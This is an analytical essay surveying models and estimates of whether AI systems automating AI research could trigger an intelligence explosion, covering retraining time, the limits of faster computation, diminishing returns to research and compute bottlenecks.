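Davidson roughly estimated that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the training time. A laboratory can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two, which is a much bigger change proportionally.

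This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. Davidson also tried a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In a typical case, efficiency became infinite after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. When the initial training run took 30 days, the 16 months fell to 10. He concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining were large.

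Both calculations let training time shrink towards zero, which is why the spreadsheet can still reach infinity. Ord expects training time to stop shrinking at some minimum. Nobody outside the companies can say how close they are to that minimum. He suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for post-training by reinforcement learning.

### The phases of an explosion

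If each round improves capability by the same factor, and rounds get shorter until they reach some minimum length, Ord expects growth to start out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. Once they can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. That ceiling might come from silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and could be far below any limit on intelligence itself.

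During the second phase, the data could look much like the approach to a singularity. The best clue that the phase was ending would be a growth rate that was still rising, but by less each year.

The fast exponential phase could be dangerous even without further acceleration. If capability doubled every year under human research, Ord's plain tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress each year and so multiply capability by 1,024. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, but that even a temporary speed-up would be a serious risk. Five years of progress in one year could skip the smaller failures that normally lead people to regulate a technology or make it safer. It would also widen the gap between competitors, since at ten times the normal pace, a laboratory one year behind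 the leader is behind by what used to be ten years of research.

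## How much performance does faster computation buy?

A program running on a computer a thousand times faster finishes the same work in a thousandth of the time, but its answers may be no better. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) therefore distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, and the first could happen without the second.

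### Inside and outside an accelerating society

Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If extra computation speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds notice no change unless they can observe the outside world, which seems to slow down. If their speed became infinite after four years, as in Solomonoff's simplified series, they could live through an endless future in those four years. But their science would advance at its usual pace by their own clocks.

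Outsiders would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. The society would also have reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from both inside and outside the society.

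I think that holds only for a society that keeps to itself. If it sent out a century's worth of new proofs and drug designs every month, people would notice, even if they couldn't follow the work behind them. Hutter also expects outsiders to notice if the society grows by turning more and more matter into computers, because they would then compete with it for resources.

If only the minds speed up, and not their surroundings, each mind has longer to think about each observation. This should improve its decisions, but the mind also gets less new information per hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what extra thinking can do with limited information. AI systems that do research are in this position, since faster chips don't speed up clinical trials.

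### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

How much a faster computer helps depends on how steeply the computation a task requires rises with the task's size. The third column below gives the sizes we assume a computer can now handle in one day. The last column is for a hypothetical computer whose speed grows as 1/(1 − t), with t in years, so that it becomes infinite after one year. One second before then, it is about 32 million times as fast as at the start.

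| Task | Cost | Size now | 1,000 times faster | One second before infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each of n items | n | 100 | 100,000 | 3.2 billion |
| Compare every pair of n items | n² | 100 | 3,162 | 560,000 |
| Simulate a cube of air with n points along each edge | n³ | 100 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Try every setting of n on–off switches until one obeys a list of rules | 2^n | 40 | 50 | 65 |

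A thousandfold speed-up multiplies the size of the largest solvable problem by about 32 when a problem of size n takes n² steps, but adds only about 10 to it when the problem takes 2^n steps. At the end of the year, the solvable size becomes infinite in all four rows, even the last, where it grows only with the logarithm of speed. But the number of switches rises by only one in the first six months, and by one more each time the remaining time halves. If speed stopped growing one second before the end of the year, the year would have added 25 switches.

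Some tasks gain nothing from faster computation. Hutter's example is tic-tac-toe, which a cheap computer already plays perfectly. Tasks scored by accuracy gain little once accuracy is high. If every tenfold speed-up halves the error rate, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time reaches 98.75 per cent after a thousandfold speed-up, and infinite speed would add only another 1.25 percentage points.

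Most real tasks also include steps that faster computers don't help with. Thorstad points out that if only nine tenths of a process can speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. For example, if waiting for an experiment takes a tenth of a project's time, doing everything else a thousand times as fast makes the whole project 9.9 times as fast.

### Computing power and performance since the 1950s

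Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected historical data on five fields and estimated how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power:

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation in performance that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
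| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, steady gains required exponentially more computation. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

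These figures aren't equally reliable. The protein estimate comes from only five systems. The oil estimate comes from one company and is adjusted because drilling got harder every year as companies used up the easy sites. Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked wrong.

A correlation over decades also can't fully separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programs, since both improved together. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power does cause the gains, because engineers test this directly. For example, the weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to find out whether twice the computing power would improve a forecast. But Thompson and colleagues accept that their estimates include the effect of changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

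The straight lines can't continue forever. If they did, nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the three-day forecast error to zero, and well before that, BP would find oil every time it drilled.

### Training and inference

Modern AI systems use computation for training, which produces the model, and for inference, which runs the model each time it answers. For training, researchers have found scaling laws, in which prediction error falls as a power of the computation used. In the best-known one, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the exponent is about 0.05, so a thousandfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 29 per cent.

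Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this error in predicting text helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it misses gains made after that stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same error after pre-training but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The gain from extra computation therefore depends on which kind of training it is used for.

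The evidence on whether more computation at inference improves performance is mixed. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the "Pro" versions of some OpenAI models use more computation per answer, respond more slowly and are more likely to be right. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, o3 scores 147.1 and o3-pro 147.5, while GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro 150.3. Both gains are well within the margin of error. GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3 and scored almost 3 points higher, a far larger gain than either model got from more computation per answer.

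But an average over many benchmarks may hide large gains on long or difficult tasks, like those in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation without a limit on computation. Models may also differ in how well they use extra computation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR proposed this in December 2026 as a hypothesis for why measures of AI progress disagree.

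### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence. Adapting an idea from Vinge, he writes that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of chess lessons. He also mentions that an Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech, while a faster processor can do it. The second point is better, because speed can turn failure into success when a program is already suitable and only lacks time, but a dog learning chess probably lacks more than time.

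Walsh's argument is weaker against a machine that can already do research. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think a million times faster than a human, which would give it over a thousand years of thought in a day. They also mention brain emulation, meaning a working computer simulation of a particular brain. A sped-up emulation of a good mathematician would start with a mathematician's abilities rather than a dog's. It might never have an idea beyond the original person, but at that speed it could produce a lifetime of mathematics in under an hour. Such a speed explosion would have very large effects, whether or not we called it an intelligence explosion.

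### Does intelligence grow more slowly than its inputs?

Thorstad uses data from Thompson and colleagues to argue that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Thorstad doubts that they did in any sense that would support predictions of an intelligence explosion.

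He is probably right that returns are less than proportional, but wrong to infer that exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing. Suppose performance is the square root of computing power. If computing power doubles every year, performance grows by 41 per cent a year, which is slower but still exponential. Performance would also have a singularity if computing power did.

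His conclusion holds if performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, as Elo ratings do in the chess data. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, and each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies a chess program's odds by about four. The odds grow less than proportionally to computing power, but they still grow exponentially when it does.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that consistently rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his article, has done so, although both better training methods and more computation contributed to its rise.

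A small difference in score can also have large consequences. Hutter notes that the Legg–Hutter measure has a maximum, so advanced agents could differ only slightly. One agent might still beat another by a tiny margin every time, and that margin could decide which survives or gains power. He compares this to sports in which a split second decides who wins everything, and admits that the analogy is weak. The analogy fits agents competing directly for a single prize, but not a task like forecasting, where a slightly better forecast is only slightly more useful.

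The most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, needed 480 specialised processors that examined 200 million positions a second. A speed explosion could therefore improve performance much more than the historical curves suggest if faster machines find better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member's view that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently, not from having more of it.

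The largest gains come from finding methods whose number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. A method that takes 2^n steps for n switches needs about a trillion steps for 40 switches. If someone found a method that takes n³ steps, a trillion steps would be enough for 10,000 switches.

### Energy, heat and distance

Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. At the limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. If a basic arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers needs about ten erasures, that allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with roughly 10^13 for chips in early 2025. Efficiency could therefore improve about three-millionfold, but only about 200-fold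 with the present type of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle improve efficiency further.

More energy would allow more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Raising that share a hundredfold, and using solar power on Earth to capture 3,000 times as much energy as the economy does now, would give AI 300,000 times its current supply. Capturing all the sun's output would multiply this by another billion.

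By these estimates, chips and energy together allow computing power to grow by a factor of about 10^20. Forethought adds a factor of about 10^12 for better software, but this is much more speculative. It is based on a comparison between human learning and the expected training of GPT-6, and on a guess at how far the human brain is from the best possible learner.

Other physical limits could matter sooner. Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten atoms wide and that chips overheat if too much power flows through them. Spreading a computer out makes it easier to cool but slows communication between its parts, because light travels only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Jafari and colleagues also count memory and bandwidth as separate limits, since a processor can't work on data that hasn't reached it. Ord points out that growth beyond the solar system can be at most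 cubic, because a civilisation expanding at a fixed speed in all directions fills a volume proportional to the cube of time. Any exponential eventually overtakes cubic growth.

Yampolskiy argues that the limits may be so distant that they have no effect on whether progress looks like an explosion. Forethought's figures support him on computing power, but how much performance improves depends on the task. With 10^20 times more computing power, our computer could compare every pair among a trillion items instead of a hundred, but could try every combination of settings for only 106 switches instead of 40.

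### Missing information and chaos

A computer can't work out facts that its data don't contain. If you flip a coin 100 times to find out how biased it is, your estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, however long you analyse the results. To reduce this to half a point, someone would have to flip the coin 10,000 times. Ord expects missing training data to limit AI in a similar way, especially where people's knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context.

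Chaotic systems are harder still, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, even with unlimited computing power. Ord adds that predicting other agents can be just as intractable, and that even a perfect reasoner would lose some games if it started from a bad enough position.

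### Problems that are hard for every machine

Some limits on performance are mathematically proven, so faster machines and better algorithms can't remove them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play perfect chess on an n × n board grows exponentially with n.

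Other limits are conjectures. The switches task belongs to a large family of problems called NP-complete. If one of them had a method whose number of steps always stayed below some fixed power of n, they all would. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. It was still unproved in early December 2026, so this limit on better algorithms remains an assumption. Even if the conjecture is false, the method might be useless in practice, for instance if it took n^100 steps.

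The quantum computers people know how to design wouldn't avoid most of these limits, though Yampolskiy suggests that they and other new kinds of machine could. For a blind search, the best possible quantum method reduces 2^n steps to about 2^(n/2), so we could search 80 switches instead of 40 if each quantum step were as fast as an ordinary one. Quantum computers can't solve Turing's problem either.

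Walsh acknowledges that these results mostly concern the worst case, and that AI systems often use shortcuts that work well on the problems people actually have. Programs for problems like the switches task routinely handle thousands of switches when the rules have a helpful structure. But he argues that shortcuts have limits too, and that even a superhuman machine won't find good approximate answers to some classes of problem. A machine can still be far better than people without solving every problem. The best chess program in 2021 was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached, which means odds of about 46 to 1 in its favor, and it was still far from perfect play.

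## Do diminishing returns to research stop the feedback?

Better tools have long helped people make better tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Such loops don't have to explode, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. But an improvement in AI can also enlarge the research workforce. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder, and slows down if it doesn't.

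### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Most models of this contest start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. Doubling the labour multiplies progress by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if λ is below 1. It can be below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

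With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 for any positive β, so A grows more slowly than exponentially. For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, the workforce L has to grow, and the growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of L.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, so that L = CA, where C is again computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

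dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

As Ord notes, with C held fixed this is the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. These are the results for λ = 0.6:

| β | Exponent 1 + λ − β | Ratio λ/β | Each doubling of A takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 19% less time than the last |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | the same time |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 23% more time than the last |

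Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses r for the ratio λ/β, not for the exponent. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ.

The ratio is roughly how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, an AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. After each doubling the system writes papers twice as fast, but research also gets harder, so the next doubling needs more papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the ratio is about 0.6, the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the ratio is about 1.7, the next two take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and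 efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Software can still improve quickly in a fizzle, even though its growth keeps slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and the ratio is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much more intelligent an AI system would become by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k = 1.0006 new ones, so the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. With k slightly below 1, the output would have levelled off.

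Yudkowsky described three positions on the equivalent of k for AI. On the first, k is below 1 because most problems need exponentially more computation for each further step in performance. Reinvested gains then soon dwindle to almost nothing. On the second, k is just above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI raises growth gradually. He defended the third, that k could be far above 1.

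One of his arguments comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though we might expect it to if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He admitted that this was greatly oversimplified. We have no scale on which to compare the two steps, and brain volume roughly tripled over the whole period, so some of the gain came from larger brains rather than better design.

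His other argument is stronger. People who invented farming, science and computers couldn't use the results to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent, so economic history leaves out a feedback loop that AI would have. In Jones's equation, this is the difference between a workforce of people and a workforce that grows with A. This is a reason to expect more feedback than in the past, but it doesn't show that λ is greater than β.

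### What past research suggests about the ratio

Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) for the finding that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. This is good evidence that β is positive, but λ could still be larger than β. For computing hardware, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. They think these figures may be too high, but even a much lower figure would be above 1.

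Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer vision, they compared the growth in training efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates:

| Field | Estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
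| Finding settings of on–off switches that obey a list of rules | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

The computer vision estimate is probably the most relevant, but its 90 per cent range is 0.8 to 2.4. Counting researchers is also a crude way to measure research. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and if some of the gains came from that growth rather than from researchers, the estimates are too high.

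Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and many improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers with a fixed amount of hardware could run fewer experiments and could not explore new scales of computation.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) make similar corrections one at a time. They start from 1.4 and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. Improvements after training raise it to 4. Slower growth in experiments lowers it to 3, and the loss of new hardware scales lowers it to 1.7. They then subtract 0.5 for the easy ideas that researchers will have used up by 2030, which leaves 1.2. Each correction is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the threshold for acceleration,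 so whether progress accelerates depends more on judgement than on measurement. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this uncertainty and implies a probability of acceleration of about 60 per cent.

### How much progress would fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden used this range in a simulation that begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. After that, the ratio determines whether the pace rises or falls. The ratio declines with each doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling, which they place 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of progress.

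The table gives the share of simulations in which a given number of years' worth of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, happens in a short period. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and hold hardware fixed, so three years' worth of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, the constant-pace columns use the same range of initial jumps but assume the pace never changes afterwards.

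| Amount of progress | Within a year, simulated | Within a year, constant pace | Within four months, simulated | Within four months, constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 17% | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback barely changes these probabilities. Nearly all of the result comes from the initial jump, and simulations that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down. Feedback matters more for short bursts, doubling the chance of three years' progress in four months. With every parameter at its median, the pace peaks less than a fifth above its level just after the jump. So even someone who doubts that λ is greater than β has reason to worry about the jump.

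Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They are least sure of the distance to the ceiling, which is partly guesswork.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that the two contribute equally, and model research input as √(labour × compute). Doubling AI labour while compute stays fixed then raises research input by 41 per cent. But labour might be a much poorer substitute for compute than this formula implies. For example, a million brilliant researchers who share one small computer may spend most of their time waiting for it.

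The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies use 2 per cent more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in each case, with compute fixed and AI able to do everything that human researchers do:

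| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ exactly 1 | λ × labour's share > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

In the last case, even unlimited labour produces only a limited amount of research if compute is fixed. Growth could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One study estimated σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when the study treated raw computing power as the input, and −0.10 when it instead used experiments near the size of the company's largest models. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't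 replace such experiments at all.

The two answers differ because AI models grew so quickly. An elasticity of 2.58 means that when compute halves in price relative to labour, companies use about six times as much of it per researcher. If experiments stayed the same size, this would look like a large switch from labour to compute. But if the largest models also need six times as much compute as before, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs three times as much relative to labour. Companies that keep running the same number of experiments at the higher price don't seem to have found a substitute for them.

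Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. A different method of calculating compute prices moves the first estimate from above 1 (2.58) to below 1 (0.89).

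Researchers might also rely on smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If full-size experiments are the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small ones.

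### Tasks that only people can do

The step L = CA also implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

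An experiment by METR supports the objection. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while returns on human labour held up much better. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about AI research in general.

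Tadepalli stops treating labour as a single quantity and uses a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which research consists of many tasks, some of which still need people. The tasks complement each other, so doing much more of one doesn't make up for neglecting another. He sets the value for how easily tasks can replace each other at 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks makes research at most 5.9 times as productive as it is with people alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

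In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains supply more AI labour, but the remaining human-only tasks are still a bottleneck unless capability improves too. Capability gains keep raising the limit that those tasks impose, but without efficiency gains they spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of the ratio λ/β, and both ratios have to be above 1.

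From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a ratio of 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of his simulations, and both ratios are above 1 in 49 per cent. The largest source of uncertainty is the speed of efficiency progress, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

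The 49 per cent is probably too high as a forecast, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The capability estimate also assumes that the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking at a steady rate relative to A, and uses METR's time horizon to measure that rate. If the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, capability could become the bottleneck instead.

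Ord regards the efficiency-only model as something of a lower bound on growth, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That view is reasonable once AI can do all of the research. Until then, the model can overstate growth because it ignores the tasks that still need people.

### Adding up the loops

Each of these models contains a few feedback loops, and Cunningham and colleagues give a general way to combine them. They draw an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it affects and label the arrow with an elasticity. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If only one quantity accumulates over time, growth accelerates when the strengths of its loops add up to more than 1.

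Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent. It also raises AI capability by 0.8 per cent, and each per cent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.75 per cent. The effect through capability is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the total is 1.1, which is above 1, so growth accelerates. If people have to check more of the AI systems' work and the 0.75 falls to 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth slows down. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through labour is λ, so the total is again 1 + λ − β.

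When several quantities accumulate, we also have to count their effects on each other. For example, better AI can earn a company more money, which buys more computing power, which leads to better AI. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in either software quality or computing power speeds up its own absolute growth by 0.8 per cent and the other's by 0.3 per cent. Neither can sustain acceleration alone. But if both rise by 1 per cent, the absolute growth of each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is more than enough for acceleration.

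Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). The elasticities form a square table, or matrix, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue is above 1. In the example, the matrix multiplies an equal rise in both quantities by 1.1, which is its dominant eigenvalue.

These tests apply only while the elasticities stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could cause temporary growth spurts. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one 100 times as efficient, total efficiency only roughly doubles. Further improvements to that process then barely increase total efficiency.

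### Is one point of capability worth 15 per cent more research?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether current feedback is strong enough, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. They left out the economic loops, which are slower, and rearranged the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

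The return to research corresponds to λ/β. They set it to 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They used Epoch's data on training compute and capability to estimate that one more ECI point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency, which takes 15 per cent more research when the return is 1. Each new point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to provide the extra research that the next one needs.

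They estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent multiply to about four. By this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

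Three weaknesses in the calculation suggest that even 9 per cent is too high. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also concerns people's own work, which is only one input to research. Finally, it comes from a survey in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one that defines the 16-point gap.

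But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have contributed about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so an average since early 2025 may be a poor estimate of the current effect.

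The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. With Anson Ho's 2026 figure of a tenfold gain per year from all kinds of software improvement, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough for acceleration. With the 2.5-fold gain that Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated for pre-training the largest models, the threshold would be about 18 per cent.

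Gundlach and colleagues also found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, they would add little once computing power stopped growing. But researchers may have concentrated on such algorithms because they expected more computing power every year. If the supply were fixed, they might find methods that make better use of small training runs.

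### Narrow and broad capability

The core feedback loop only requires AI systems to get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Of the two, only narrow capability is part of the condition for accelerating efficiency. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to it and whether that amount shrinks.

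Suppose efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. The first doubling adds 10 points to some measure of broad capability, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. Broad capability then rises by a steady 10 points a year. Efficiency becomes infinite after two years, by which time broad capability has gained only 20 points.

Progress could accelerate narrowly if training data ran short for practical skills but not for writing algorithms. A computer can quickly test whether a new algorithm runs faster, whereas judging a business strategy or a medical treatment may take years. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to reach other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including programming and much of mathematics, while messier work could improve slowly. But a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and the messier work could then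 catch up quickly.

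## What does cooperation among many agents add?

Much of the feedback in the research models comes from running more AI researchers at once. A hundred copies of an agent do as much thinking in a day as one agent running a hundred times as fast, but the fast agent is more useful. If it has enough memory, it can do each copy's work in turn and finish at the same time as they do. The copies can't always match the fast agent, because some work has to be done in order. If a proof has a hundred steps that each take a copy one day and depend on the previous result, the copies need a hundred days and the fast agent needs one.

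Adding copies is easier than speeding up one agent, though. A company with more chips can run more copies straight away, whereas making one agent think a hundred times as fast would probably take faster chips or a differently built model.

### Duplicated work and serial work

Copies often repeat each other's work. Jones's equation represents this loss with λ. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress only 10 times as fast. Making progress 100 times as fast would take 10,000 times as many researchers.

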